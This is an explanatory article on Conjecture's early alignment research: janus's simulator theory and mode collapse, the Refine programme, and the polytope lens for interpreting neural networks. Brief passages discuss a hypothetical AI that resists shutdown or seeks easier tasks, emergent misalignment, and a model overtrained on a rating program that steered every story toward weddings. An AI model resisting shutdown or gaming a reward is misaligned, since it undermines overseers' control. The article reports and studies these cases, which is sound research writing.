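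The distinction changes how one interprets a test result. It would be a mistake to blame the laws of physics when a student fails an exam, even though they govern how the student's pen moves. Janus thought researchers made a similar mistake when they said that GPT-3 had got a question wrong, since another prompt might produce a character who gets it right. Rewriting a list-sorting task as Python code, for example, had raised GPT-3's accuracy by 400%, and reordering the examples in a prompt had raised benchmark scores by up to 30%.

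### Why a predictor need not be an agent

Reinforcement learning rewards a system for the results of its actions, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to the reward and can produce a system that pursues a goal. GPT's original training is different because the next token always comes from existing text, so the network's predictions don't affect it. Training therefore doesn't strengthen any tendency to steer a text towards passages that are easier to predict.

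GPT's output also shows no single goal. The same network will write a villain's plan and then the villain's downfall, and a character can disappear for good when the scene changes. Janus generalised from this that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, and with any level of competence up to the model's own limit, and called this the "prediction orthogonality thesis". A better predictor does not have to simulate more competent agents, just as an intelligent person can predict what a foolish one will do.

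Gwern Branwen, a writer who had experimented extensively with GPT-3, had suggested that people who use it long enough come to see it as an agent that cares only about playing roles. Janus objected that such an agent should also want easier text to predict, try to improve itself and resist being switched off. Nothing in GPT's training encouraged any of this, and janus had seen no sign of it.

Janus cautioned that the argument applies only to a network that has learned exactly what its training rewards, and nobody could confirm that GPT had. Janus also noted that the network does not work only on the next token. Training adjusts the computation at each token to help predict later ones, because attention heads at later positions use its results. The argument makes it less likely that the network has dangerous goals of its own, but people who run it can still produce characters that do, and a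 simulated agent can do harm if someone connects its output to the world.

People at EleutherAI were clearly discussing these ideas, but the record does not show that janus's experiments were an EleutherAI project. Gao, Leahy, Reynolds and McDonell had already written in the GPT-NeoX-20B paper that a language model's apparent goals change with its prompt, and Branwen had made his remark about role-playing on EleutherAI's Discord server. Janus thanked Gao for comments on a draft but attributed the idea to long sessions with GPT-3, some of which produced hundreds of pages of continuous text.

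### What readers objected to

Much of the disagreement was about the meaning of "simulator". The word could describe just the loop that generates text, with the network supplying the rule for each step. It could also mean that the network contains a working model of whatever produced the original text, perhaps down to the writer's thoughts, and runs that model forward. One critic who rejected the central thesis argued that many of the essay's sentences made sense only with the second meaning. Janus later wrote that the essay's points were mostly obvious and uncontroversial, and that it gave people words for them.

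Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of alignment research, gave a reason to doubt the second meaning in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), though he was probably not responding to janus. For example, a web page might list the number 8,633 followed by its prime factors, 89 and 97. The writer could choose the two primes and multiply them, but a network that processes text from left to right encounters 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict what follows. Predicting a text can therefore be harder than writing it, and the network's computation may be nothing like the writer's thinking. This doesn't undermine janus's distinction between the network and its characters, but it is a good reason not to assume that a predictor can never be more capable than the people it learned from.

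Another critic objected that the simulator idea doesn't explain a model's output. Saying that a model wrote a sentence because it was simulating someone who would write it doesn't explain how the network chose the character or the words. The objection is fair, and it's why the idea could not replace interpretability research.

Janus also made a factual error. To show that a predictor can outperform the behaviour it learned from, the essay cited the Decision Transformer, a network that learns to control simulated robots and play games by predicting sequences of actions. Janus said the network had matched the best reinforcement learning methods after training on random behaviour. A reader who had run such experiments replied that, in simulated robot tasks, training on random data gave only 4% of the performance that expert data gave. Janus's general point could still be right, but this example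 was poor evidence for it.

Several readers asked whether a simulator could help with alignment research. If asked for a superhuman plan, a model trained on human writing might produce a human's idea of one. One suggestion was to label every training document with its date and source, then ask the model for a highly cited scientific paper from a future year. The labels would separate real papers from science fiction, but they would not ensure that the model knew enough to write such a paper.

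### Mode collapse

One reader was surprised that janus had said so little about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model further to produce answers that would get high ratings. This gives the model's output consequences, which it lacked in the original training. Janus replied that Conjecture already had a project on the subject. Some of the project's observations appeared in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which Conjecture published on 8 November 2022.

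Janus compared OpenAI's davinci, which was trained only to predict text, with text-davinci-002, which was also trained to follow instructions. When asked "Are bugs real?", davinci gave a wide range of answers. Text-davinci-002 almost always replied that the question had no one answer, and it gave many of the words in its reply a probability of more than 99%. Janus called this mode collapse, after a problem in which image generators produce the same few pictures repeatedly.

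Random numbers provided a clearer test. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. Text-davinci-002 put far more on 97 than on any other number. In other versions of the question, its most likely number had a probability of about 10% to 70%, and the bias remained when the prompt attributed the number to a fair die. The bias nearly disappeared when janus asked the model to act as a Python interpreter running a random-number function, so the model could still produce a fairly even spread, although it didn't with most prompts.

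Some people thought that the model merely behaved as if its temperature were too low. Temperature is a setting, T, that changes how evenly a program samples from a model's predictions:

pᵢ(T) ∝ pᵢ^(1/T)

At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they are, and higher values make them more even. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, raising T to 1.4 lowers the larger probability only to about 0.96. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, most of which make no sense at any given point, and together they gain probability faster than the few sensible alternatives. Janus found that a temperature of 1.4 made little difference to the answers about bugs. At 1.9 the model produced nonsense, but its output stayed close to its usual answer until the first nonsensical word.

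The model also returned to its usual answer after interruptions. In one reply, janus inserted a claim that people who believe in bugs mistake shadows for real things. The model continued from that claim, then ended with exactly the same sentence as before. Janus called such endings attractors and found none in davinci. Even an unusual writing task could trigger them. When janus asked for comic stories about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, the narrator kept walking out just as the story began.

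Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, told janus about an extreme case. His colleagues had overtrained a model to write text that another program rated as positive, and whatever story it began, it ended up describing a wedding party. In at least one case it finished the story, inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding. Janus thought this kind of behaviour looked more like an agent pursuing a goal than a simulator.

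### The correction

The post's original title was "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". On 19 November janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, because several credible sources had said that OpenAI did not use RLHF to train text-davinci-002. OpenAI had used the same human ratings in what it called a "similar but slightly different" way. It later explained that it had trained the model to imitate answers written by people and model-generated answers that had received the highest rating. Janus removed RLHF from the title, apologised for spreading the mistake and noted that dozens of people had heard the claim over several months without contradicting it.

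The correction does not affect what janus observed, but it removes the main evidence for the explanation. Imitating selected answers is still a form of prediction, so the contrast between a simulator and a model trained on the results of its actions could not explain this case. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023) went further, reporting that text-davinci-002 showed more collapse than a model that had received RLHF, and that RLHF models sometimes gave more varied output than the original model. A commenter on the same post who had worked with samples had the opposite impression, that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, seemed much more collapsed than text-davinci-002. These early comparisons did not settle which training method causes more collapse.

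Some loss of variety is also intentional. If a model assigns an 80% probability to a statement, its developers usually want it to answer "probably" every time, rather than "yes" in four replies out of five. This explains why an assistant gives consistent answers to factual questions, but not why it would give 97 more often than other numbers when asked for a random number.

Mode collapse has since become a common term for the loss of variety that follows this kind of further training. Branwen's *Generative AI mode collapse* uses it for the sameness of chatbot prose and for models that keep writing rhyming poetry. In 2025, *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper listed in Branwen's *‘AI mode collapse’ directory*, proposed a remedy. In a later review of the post, janus thought it had been useful mainly for popularising the term and as an example of studying a model's open-ended behaviour before deciding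 what to measure.

The simulator idea has received less attention since then. Academic researchers who gave language models psychological questionnaires found that the models' apparent values and personality changed with the context, as janus would have expected. LessWrong writers returned to the idea in early 2026 with *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* and *Experimental Evidence for Simulator Theory*. The second post draws support from emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model to misbehave in one narrow task can make it misbehave in many others. A change in which character the model plays would explain this finding, but other explanations remain possible. Neither post attracted much attention, with scores of 58 and 25 points.

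The vocabulary is still useful for describing a chatbot's persona, which is a character the network produces rather than the network itself. The argument that the network has no goals of its own is harder to apply today. It relied on GPT's predictions having no consequences during training, but developers now give their main models a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which outputs do have consequences.

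### Shimi's work on method

Adam Shimi was mostly responsible for the third direction on the agenda, the history and philosophy of alignment. Conjecture planned to map the existing approaches, translate between them, revisit ideas that researchers had abandoned too quickly and propose new ones. It hoped this would make the field more varied without making it less productive, and help researchers notice assumptions they had stopped questioning.

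Shimi (2022), in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, illustrated the problem with examples from sociology. A researcher who uses a random survey may rely on the assumption that who knows whom doesn't affect the result, even though the method seems objective. Similarly, a researcher who asks children to sort their games into three categories, and then treats the result as proof that the categories are real, has learned very little, because the children had no other option. Shimi borrowed the phrase "epistemological vigilance" from French philosophy of science, where it means constantly checking the assumptions behind one's concepts and experiments. He thought alignment researchers needed this habit just as much, since they were trying to understand systems that did not exist yet.

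By September, Shimi's team was trying to make this more practical. Conjecture's *Methodological Therapy* (2022) drew on interviews with alignment researchers, including Evan Hubinger, Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth. The team proposed to look for "cached methodologies", meaning research habits that people follow without asking whether they suit the problem. One example was the belief that a researcher must prove a statement to find out whether it is true. The team would then examine these habits and suggest alternatives.

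The team also admitted that it could not yet explain, to itself or to outsiders, how its work would help, and in particular how a better understanding of science would quickly improve alignment research. That was a serious gap for a company that expected AGI soon, because studies of scientific method usually take a long time to influence what scientists do.

### Refine, the incubator for new researchers

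Shimi's other project was Refine, a three-month programme for people who wanted to develop their own approaches to alignment. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) justified the programme on the grounds that no existing approach seemed likely to solve the whole problem, and that important discoveries in science had often come from combining many partial views. But new researchers, it said, usually adopted the views of the established researchers they learned from, while those who worked alone had trouble getting feedback.

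SERI MATS, a larger training programme, matched newcomers with experienced researchers who already had an agenda. Shimi instead looked for resourceful people with unusual ideas, and wrote in April that experience in alignment could be a disadvantage if it had made someone too attached to one view. He acted as a general mentor. Participants would spend two weeks on the philosophy of science and the main problems of alignment, then ten weeks proposing ideas, discussing their weaknesses and writing them up. They did not have to work on Conjecture's own projects.

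The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker linked to effective altruism, paid for the first round, which ran from August to October 2022 in France and then London. The participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. Five established researchers, including Hubinger, Kosoy and Wentworth, agreed to assess at least some of the work.

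The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. Bloom's index in *Refine* includes posts by Chin and Bricman. Chin asked what would follow from treating AI safety as an ordinary engineering safety problem. Bricman wrote about testing alignment proposals against different risk scenarios and about tying a network's internal representations to human ones.

Conjecture published Shimi's assessment, *What I Learned Running Refine*, on 24 November, the day after its company retrospective. Shimi scored the programme zero out of five on its original aim of producing researchers with radically new agendas. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were fairly close to existing approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working directly on alignment.

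Shimi blamed the programme's design. He had advertised mainly on websites and chat servers used by effective altruists and the rationalist community around LessWrong, so he was unlikely to find a linguist or a sociologist. Every participant lacked at least one quality needed to start independent research immediately, such as a tolerance for insecure work or a willingness to abandon mistaken ideas. He also thought he should have given participants more exercises, a broader survey of the field and earlier practice in finding faults with alignment proposals.

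The participants were much happier with the result. All five said they would highly recommend the programme and had found it more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several established researchers thought the participants understood the alignment problem deeply by the end, though some participants had already worked in the field before they arrived. Other researchers gave negative feedback. Someone who later discussed the programme with Shimi thought his verdict was too harsh, because genuinely new directions are rare even when everything goes well, and three months is a short time to find one.

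Five people are too few to show whether this kind of training works, but Shimi had set a clear target beforehand and openly reported that he had missed it. The other two directions on the agenda had no such target. Shimi decided not to run a second round because other programmes were already training new researchers, and he had come to think that creating more of them put off the harder question of what they should do to solve alignment. He wanted to work on that question himself, with his team at Conjecture.

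## What is the polytope lens, and did its predictions hold?

Conjecture's interpretability researchers, unlike most of their colleagues, published testable predictions. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argued that directions alone cannot explain how a neural network works, and proposed studying polytopes too. A polytope is a region of a layer's input space within which the rest of the network acts as a single affine map, meaning it multiplies every input by the same matrix and then adds the same vector. They made three predictions about these regions and tested them on InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah's team had studied, and GPT2-small, a small language model. They reported that two predictions held and the third held only in part.

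Black and colleagues posted the work on the Alignment Forum on 23 September 2022 and released it as a formal paper in November. Black and Lee Sharkey were joint lead authors, and all three of Conjecture's founders were among the eleven authors. Olah, Gao and several other outside researchers gave feedback.

### Two problems with directions

The first complaint was that directions, like single neurons, can be polysemantic. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to dog noses and metal poles, for example, and one in GPT2-Medium responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions. A well-chosen combination of neurons can often separate such meanings, but directions in superposition overlap, so some of them must be polysemantic too. The network relies on its ReLUs to remove the small unwanted activations this overlap causes. Black and colleagues concluded that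 an explanation based on directions also has to account for the ReLU.

The second complaint was about scaling. If an activation's direction carries its meaning and its length only its strength, then doubling all of a layer's activations should not change the meaning. In a purely linear network, this would only double the final scores, so the top class would stay the same. Black and colleagues scaled the activations in hidden layers of InceptionV1 and found that the predicted class changed as they increased the factor. For example, the network classified a picture of a cougar as a cheetah.

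Some people thought this experiment was unfair because such large activations never occur in the network's normal use. Black and colleagues agreed, and said this was why they wanted a new description. A direction apparently keeps its meaning only within a certain range, and the idea that features are directions does not indicate where that range ends. Anyone who wants to know when a model might behave unpredictably needs to know that limit.

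The Conjecture researchers did not want to abandon directions. The meaning had shifted only slightly, since a cheetah is still a big cat, and Olah's team had used directions to rebuild some of InceptionV1's curve detectors by hand.

### How a network divides up its input

A single ReLU neuron divides its input space into a region where it is on and a region where it is off. The boundary between them is a straight line if there are two inputs and a flat surface called a hyperplane if there are more. The neuron's weights set the boundary's angle, and its constant term sets the position.

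Consider a layer with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons. The first neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − 1) and the second computes ReLU(x₂ − 1). Their boundaries are the lines x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, which divide the plane into four polytopes. In each one, the layer follows a different formula:

| Polytope | Neurons on | Spline code | Output of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 | Neither | 00 | (0, 0) |
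| x₁ > 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 | First | 10 | (x₁ − 1, 0) |
| x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ > 1 | Second | 01 | (0, x₂ − 1) |
| x₁ > 1 and x₂ > 1 | Both | 11 | (x₁ − 1, x₂ − 1) |

The spline code is a list of ones and zeros that records which neurons are on. The input (2, 0.5) has the code 10 and gives the output (1, 0). Tripling the input to (6, 1.5) changes the code to 11 and gives the output (5, 0.5). The output changes direction even though the input doesn't, because scaling the input by more than two raises its second coordinate above 1, which switches on the second neuron.

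A second layer adds boundaries that bend. Suppose a third neuron adds the two outputs and subtracts 3. It switches on at x₁ = 4 where only the first neuron is on, at x₂ = 4 where only the second is on, and along the sloping line x₁ + x₂ = 5 where both are on. These three pieces form one bent boundary. The spline code now has three digits, and seven of the eight possible codes occur. The code 001 is impossible because the third neuron's input is −3 when the other two are off.

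The same construction works for any run of layers in a ReLU network. For two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the map inside a polytope is

f(x) = D₂W₂D₁W₁x + c

where D₁ and D₂ are matrices with the digits of the spline code on their diagonals and zeros elsewhere, and c is a constant vector. The code therefore names a region of the input space and also records the route that an input takes through the network, since it shows which neurons take part.

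Real networks have an enormous number of polytopes. InceptionV1's inception5a layer receives 40,768 numbers, and the boundaries of all the later neurons divide the space of possible inputs to that layer. The number of polytopes can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, although earlier research found that it grows less than one might expect.

### What makes two polytopes similar?

No one could give every polytope its own label, so Black and colleagues looked for groups of similar ones. They compared spline codes by their Hamming distance, the number of digits that differ. The codes 10 and 11 have a distance of 1, and the codes 10 and 01 have a distance of 2.

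Two polytopes that share a boundary normally differ in a single digit, so nearly the same neurons are active in both. Black and colleagues therefore expected a small Hamming distance to mean a small difference between the maps. One way to measure that difference is to subtract one matrix from the other and take the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the two-neuron example, the maps for 10 and 11 differ by 1, and those for 10 and 01 differ by √2, or about 1.41.

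The rule is only approximate. If the second neuron had a weight of 100 instead of 1, switching it on would change the map by 100, but the Hamming distance would still be 1. Sharkey acknowledged in a reply to a reader that nothing limits the difference between neighbours if the weights can be arbitrarily large.

If the rule holds well enough, a network can treat two inputs alike by placing them in nearby polytopes. Black and colleagues therefore suggested that a feature might be a group of nearby polytopes with similar maps. Polytopes describe exactly what a ReLU network computes, but they are much harder to think about than directions. Black and colleagues accepted that the idea would need more predictive power to justify the added difficulty.

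### The earlier spline theory

Most of the mathematics was already several years old. In 2018, Randall Balestriero and Richard Baraniuk had described deep networks in terms of splines, which are functions made of simple pieces joined together. They used a kind of spline that takes the largest of several affine functions:

z(x) = max over r of (aᵣ · x + bᵣ)

Taking the maximum selects the right piece without first working out which region x is in. A ReLU neuron is the case with two pieces, one of which is always zero. A layer is a set of such neurons, and a deep network applies its layers in sequence.

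Other researchers had anticipated parts of this. Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton pointed out in 2010 that N ReLU neurons can create up to 2ᴺ regions, each with its own linear model. Rupesh Srivastava and colleagues later grouped the codes from the last layer of a small network that recognised handwritten digits. Black and colleagues credited this work and said that people interpreting language models had largely overlooked it. They added to it by proposing polytopes as a unit of meaning and looking for evidence in larger networks.

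### Do groups of polytopes have a single meaning?

Black and colleagues first predicted that a polysemantic direction would overlap with several monosemantic regions, which each have one meaning. They expected any small enough region of activation space to be monosemantic because a network usually treats nearby points in similar ways.

They used HDBSCAN to find such regions, an algorithm that groups points in crowded areas and leaves out isolated ones. For GPT2-small they used text from the Pile, the dataset EleutherAI had built. Sharkey explained that they took six of the 1,024 tokens in each passage, skipping the first 100, and grouped them by the activations of all 3,072 neurons in an MLP layer. Most clusters seemed to have one meaning. In InceptionV1 some contained particular kinds of animal, and in the later layers of GPT2-small some contained DNA sequences or particular emotional states.

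The researchers then grouped the spline codes instead of the activations. They were mildly surprised that this also worked, because a code omits how strongly each neuron is on. They explained that each digit in a code limits the possible activations, and thousands of these limits together leave only a small region. One cluster in an early layer contained "http" and "https". Clusters in later layers contained different words for groups of patients in medical trials, decimal points in numbers, and expressions for lengths of time. They were unsure how to label another cluster, which might have been about words followed by commas or a type of pronoun.

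This was a weak test. Black and colleagues judged the clusters by looking at examples and did not report what share were monosemantic. They also noted that any algorithm that groups sufficiently close points should produce such clusters. Someone who thinks of features as directions would also expect this, since similar inputs should have similar activations on either view.

A forum reader made this objection and suggested a better test. The researchers could take one polysemantic direction, measure how far each input lies along it, and see whether the inputs fall into separate groups with one meaning each. If they did, it would be surprising and strong evidence for the polytope lens. The paper does not include this test for any direction already known to be polysemantic.

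The closest experiment favoured directions. Black and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which describes a set of activations as sums of a small number of directions with no negative entries. They found 64 directions in the fourth layer of GPT2-small, measured the angle between each direction and each activation, and coloured the activations by spline-code cluster. If a direction changed its meaning from one polytope to another, the activations closest to it should have come from unrelated clusters.

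Instead, the NMF directions were largely monosemantic, and the same method found monosemantic directions in InceptionV1. Black and colleagues concluded that both models use directions to some extent, and that some directions keep their meaning across all the polytopes of a layer. Their charts showed only the activations closest to each direction, so a second meaning among the weaker matches could have gone unnoticed. The results were still evidence against the strongest version of their own idea, and they reported this clearly.

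### Are there more boundaries between classes?

The second prediction was that networks have more polytope boundaries between things with different meanings. A network needs ReLUs to keep overlapping features apart and to separate classes that no single flat boundary could divide, so the boundaries should be concentrated where those separations happen.

Black and colleagues first looked for this visually. They took a flat slice through the input space of inception5a that passed through the activations for three images, calculated the spline code at every point of a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, and coloured the slice by how often the code changed. The boundaries were densest between the three images, but there were too many to compare classes by eye.

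They therefore compared pairs of images by dividing the Hamming distance between their spline codes by the ordinary distance between their activations:

density = (number of digits that differ) / (distance between the activations)

Dividing by distance matters because images of different classes are usually further apart, so a straight line between them would cross more boundaries anyway. If two activations are 10 units apart and their codes differ in 200 digits, the density is 20. If another pair differ in 360 digits but are 20 units apart, the density is 18.

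In the trained network, the average density was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (Welch's t-test, t(1873.3) = −14.7, p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶). It was small, however, and Black and colleagues warned readers that the vertical axis of their chart started at 80%.

Two further results support their interpretation. Density was not lower within classes in an untrained network, so the effect came from training. The effect also grew in layers closer to the output, where activations are more closely related to an image's class. Two photographs of dogs, for example, may share few lines and curves, but both show fur and a dog's face.

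A related experiment gave less support. Black and colleagues moved gradually from the activations for one image to those for another, estimating the polytope density at points in between. In one example from an early layer, the density was highest in the middle, where the predicted class changed often, but they called the trend relatively weak. In later layers, the average density fell during the transition, which they took as a sign that these layers separate meanings more cleanly.

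The second prediction held for InceptionV1, but this is little evidence that polytopes are a better unit of description than directions. A classifier has to treat different classes differently, and a ReLU network has to switch neurons on or off to do more than a linear model could, so someone who prefers directions could accept the whole result. It would have been more useful to know whether polytope boundaries could reveal a distinction that directions had missed.

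### Do boundaries show where a direction loses its meaning?

Black and colleagues hoped their third prediction would solve the scaling problem. They expected that as a researcher scales up an activation, the network's predicted class would change where the activation crosses many polytope boundaries. If so, a dense band of boundaries would mark where a direction's meaning changes.

They scaled activations in inception3a, an earlier layer of InceptionV1, and plotted the local density of boundaries next to the scores for each class. The density peaked roughly halfway between the original activation and zero. It did so in every direction they tried, even random ones, as if a shell of boundaries surrounded the origin. Sharkey later explained that the boundaries continue beyond the shell, which is just a region many of them pass through.

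The peak was on the opposite side from the one predicted. When Black and colleagues scaled an activation up, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, yet the predicted class still changed many times. They concluded that the boundaries show only how small an activation can become before its direction loses its meaning. They gave no upper limit, although large activations had caused the original problem with the cougar.

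They suggested that large activations can move a long way even when the maps change little. The class can also change within a single polytope for a simpler reason. Within one polytope, the score for each class is a constant plus a multiple of the scaling factor s. Suppose the score for cougar is 4 + s and the score for cheetah is 1 + 2s. Cougar leads until s reaches 3, then cheetah does, although no neuron has switched on or off. The network applies the same map to every input in a polytope, but that map includes a constant, so scaling can still change the answer.

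The untrained network had no shell, which would suggest that training creates the shell. The comparison is less convincing because the untrained network gave nearly the same output for different inputs, and Black and colleagues did not investigate why.

### What the paper left unsolved

Black and colleagues were not sure whether the benefits of polytopes outweighed the drawbacks. They wrote that polytopes might add relatively little if networks mostly represent features as directions.

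The greatest difficulty with polytopes was decomposition, or breaking an activation into parts that a person can understand separately. Directions make this easy in principle, because a researcher can add the direction for "sunny day" to the direction for "duck" to represent a duck on a sunny day. Clusters of polytopes can't be combined this way, because each activation belongs to only one cluster. One forum reader used the duck example to ask how anyone could extract what photographs of sunny days have in common from a set of polytopes.

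Sharkey replied that this was one of the main questions to answer before polytopes could be really useful. He said a small region might have one meaning at one level of abstraction but combine several simpler features. He suggested looking for directions among the spline codes, with each direction standing for a route through several layers. But he strongly expected these routes to share neurons, in which case researchers could not simply add them together, and he did not know how to avoid that.

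Polytopes also fit transformers less well than ReLU networks. GPT-2 and many other language models use smoothed activation functions, so their polytopes have blurred edges. Balestriero and Baraniuk had already extended their theory to such functions by replacing the ones and zeros with the probability that an input belongs to each region. Black and colleagues still used ones and zeros in their codes for GPT2-small, so those codes were only approximate. Attention is harder to include because it multiplies activations from different tokens together, and they left it as an open question.

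Black and colleagues did argue against relying on directions alone. Even if researchers found a direction for every feature, the features would still overlap, and which neurons switched on would depend on which features occurred together, so it would be hard to predict a network's behaviour from the list of features without running it. They thought a full explanation might need both a large set of directions and an account of polytopes. They also imagined describing a network as a flow between regions, in which early layers receive two very different pictures of cats and later layers bring them together.

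Other researchers could not easily check the results because the code relied on Conjecture's internal systems and the company had no plans to release it.

### Nanda's objection

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who had given feedback on the paper, raised two objections on the forum. The first concerned layer normalisation, which rescales a token's vector each time a part of a transformer reads it from the residual stream. Rescaling does no harm if features are directions, but if they are polytopes, it could push a vector into a different one. The amount of rescaling also depends on every feature present, so a network could not easily control it. Nanda thought this should strongly favour the use of directions in transformers.

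Sharkey agreed that this seemed reasonable and said the team had not thought much about layer normalisation. He added that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes. For example, if every boundary passes through the origin, scaling an activation never moves it into another polytope. Without its constants, the two-neuron example behaves this way, since (2, 0.5) and (6, 1.5) have the same code and give outputs in the same direction. But he wrote that each layer is still nonlinear and that an explanation would probably have to account for that. In his view, polytopes become relevant when researchers try to explain how a network does things that a perfectly linear model could not.

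In the last reply of the exchange, Nanda said that this misrepresented the case for directions, because nobody claims that the whole network is linear. Researchers look for meaningful directions after the nonlinear step, and they study circuits to work out how the nonlinear steps turn one set of meaningful directions into another. He mentioned his own work on a network that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. He also pointed out that every ReLU network divides its input into polytopes, even one with random weights, so the mathematics is always true and the question is whether polytopes make a network easier to understand.

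Nanda's objection is strong. A researcher can accept that a ReLU changes directions and still describe the layers on either side of it in terms of directions, and the NMF result suggests that this is possible. The scaling evidence also came entirely from InceptionV1, which lacks the layer normalisation found in transformers. Sharkey was right that someone must still explain what happens at the nonlinear step. The paper showed how to name each possible outcome of that step, but not how to explain simply why it occurs.

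### Polytopes and stable regions

Two years later, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, compared polytopes with the regions in which a language model's output stays roughly the same. They took the vectors A and B that a model produces after its first layer for the last tokens of two prompts. They then moved from A to B in small steps and measured how much the final output changed:

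d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

Here F stands for the rest of the model, and α rises from 0 to 1. If the model responded equally to every step, d would rise in a straight line. For the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", d stayed nearly flat at first, jumped sharply and then levelled off. Janiak and colleagues took this as evidence that the two prompts lie in separate stable regions with a narrow boundary between them. The jumps were absent in untrained models and became sharper with more training and in larger models.

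They counted the neurons that switched sign between the two ends in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. Typically, hundreds or thousands of the layer's 4,864 neurons switched, although the output had jumped only once. A stable region therefore seems to contain many polytopes, and crossing a polytope boundary usually doesn't noticeably change the output.

This makes the polytopes themselves less useful, because only a tiny minority of their boundaries matter and the spline code does not distinguish those from the rest. It does not refute Black and colleagues, who had always expected meaning to belong to groups of polytopes. Janiak and colleagues had only indirect evidence about the size of the regions. They studied a handful of fairly small models and noted that Gemma, Google's family of open models, did not show the same pattern.

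Their claim that stable regions reflect meaning is less certain. In a larger sample, the pairs of prompts with the smoothest transitions consistently ended in the same token, and the pairs with the sharpest jumps ended in different tokens. One smooth pair was two unrelated passages ending in "the". The regions may partly reflect which token comes last, especially so early in the network.

### Where researchers use polytopes now

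Conjecture wanted interpretability methods that would work on very large networks, but the number of polytopes makes this very difficult. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) examines a transformer with only two layers and 256 active neurons in each MLP layer. Across 220,738 inputs, the first MLP layer produced 67,313 different on-off patterns and the second produced 145,834, an average of about 1.5 inputs per pattern in the second layer. That is too few to show what the inputs in a typical polytope have in common. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) uses polytopes to explain individual decisions, but notes that the best methods for listing all of a network's polytopes can handle only thousands of neurons, and most modern networks have at least ten times as many.

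One way around this problem is to study the local maps without listing the polytopes. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) summarises each local map as one vector, called a centroid, by adding up the rows of its matrix. In the two-neuron example, the centroid is (1, 0) for the code 10 and (1, 1) for the code 11. Walker and colleagues hypothesise that features are directions among these centroids instead of among the activations. This resembles Sharkey's suggestion of looking for directions among spline codes, though they do not cite the Conjecture paper. Balestriero and Baraniuk are co-authors, and the work builds directly on their earlier theory.

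Walker and colleagues share the worry that a direction in the activations may have no effect on what the network does, because later layers may not use it. To test this, they trained networks to classify pictures of clothes in ten different colours and varied how closely the colour matched the type of clothing. A simple classifier could predict the colour from the activations even when the colour was random and therefore useless for the task, but it could predict the colour from the centroids only to the extent that the colour was relevant.

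They also tried the method on language models. Earlier researchers had tested the neurons in a layer of GPT2-Large one at a time and found one responsible for predicting the word "an". A score based on centroids placed that neuron in the top 0.2% of its layer, which leaves around ten candidates to check. In Llama-3.1-8B, classifiers based on centroids recognised true statements in new datasets better than classifiers based on activations. Calculating centroids took only about 10 to 15% longer than extracting activations.

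These results are better than those of Black and colleagues, and suggest that the local maps contain useful information that activations lack. But a centroid leaves out much of the map. For example, a layer that swaps its two inputs and a layer that leaves them unchanged both have the centroid (1, 1). The picture of separate regions is also only approximate for transformers.

Other researchers apply the same geometry to sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features. In *SplInterp*, Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) treat a sparse autoencoder as a spline and use spline theory to develop a new training method. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines a region for each pattern of active and inactive neurons in a sparse autoencoder, much as a spline code does, and compares human concepts with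 these regions. Both papers use polytopes to analyse a method based on directions, so the two ideas are no longer alternatives to each other.

Outside this work, polytopes appear mostly in vision research and mathematics. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) explains image classifiers with a different kind of polytope, which has a corner for each on-off pattern. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses the spline theory to study unusually large activations. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) examines how a network's polytopes connect to one another.

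Polytopes have not replaced directions as the usual unit of interpretability research. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes a shift from neurons to directions and low-dimensional manifolds, which are curved surfaces within activation space. This supports Black and colleagues' first complaint, about neurons, and partly supports their doubt that straight directions are enough. Sharkey has also changed his approach. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, he described a method that breaks up a network's parameters instead of its activations.

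## What did decomposing weight matrices show?

Conjecture researchers had tried to break up a network's parameters before Sharkey developed his method. In late 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black published an Alignment Forum post about the weight matrices of GPT-2, an early family of OpenAI language models. They split each matrix into simple parts using singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard tool from linear algebra, and translated the parts into lists of tokens. In the later layers, most of the lists had an obvious theme, such as politics, newspapers or fire.

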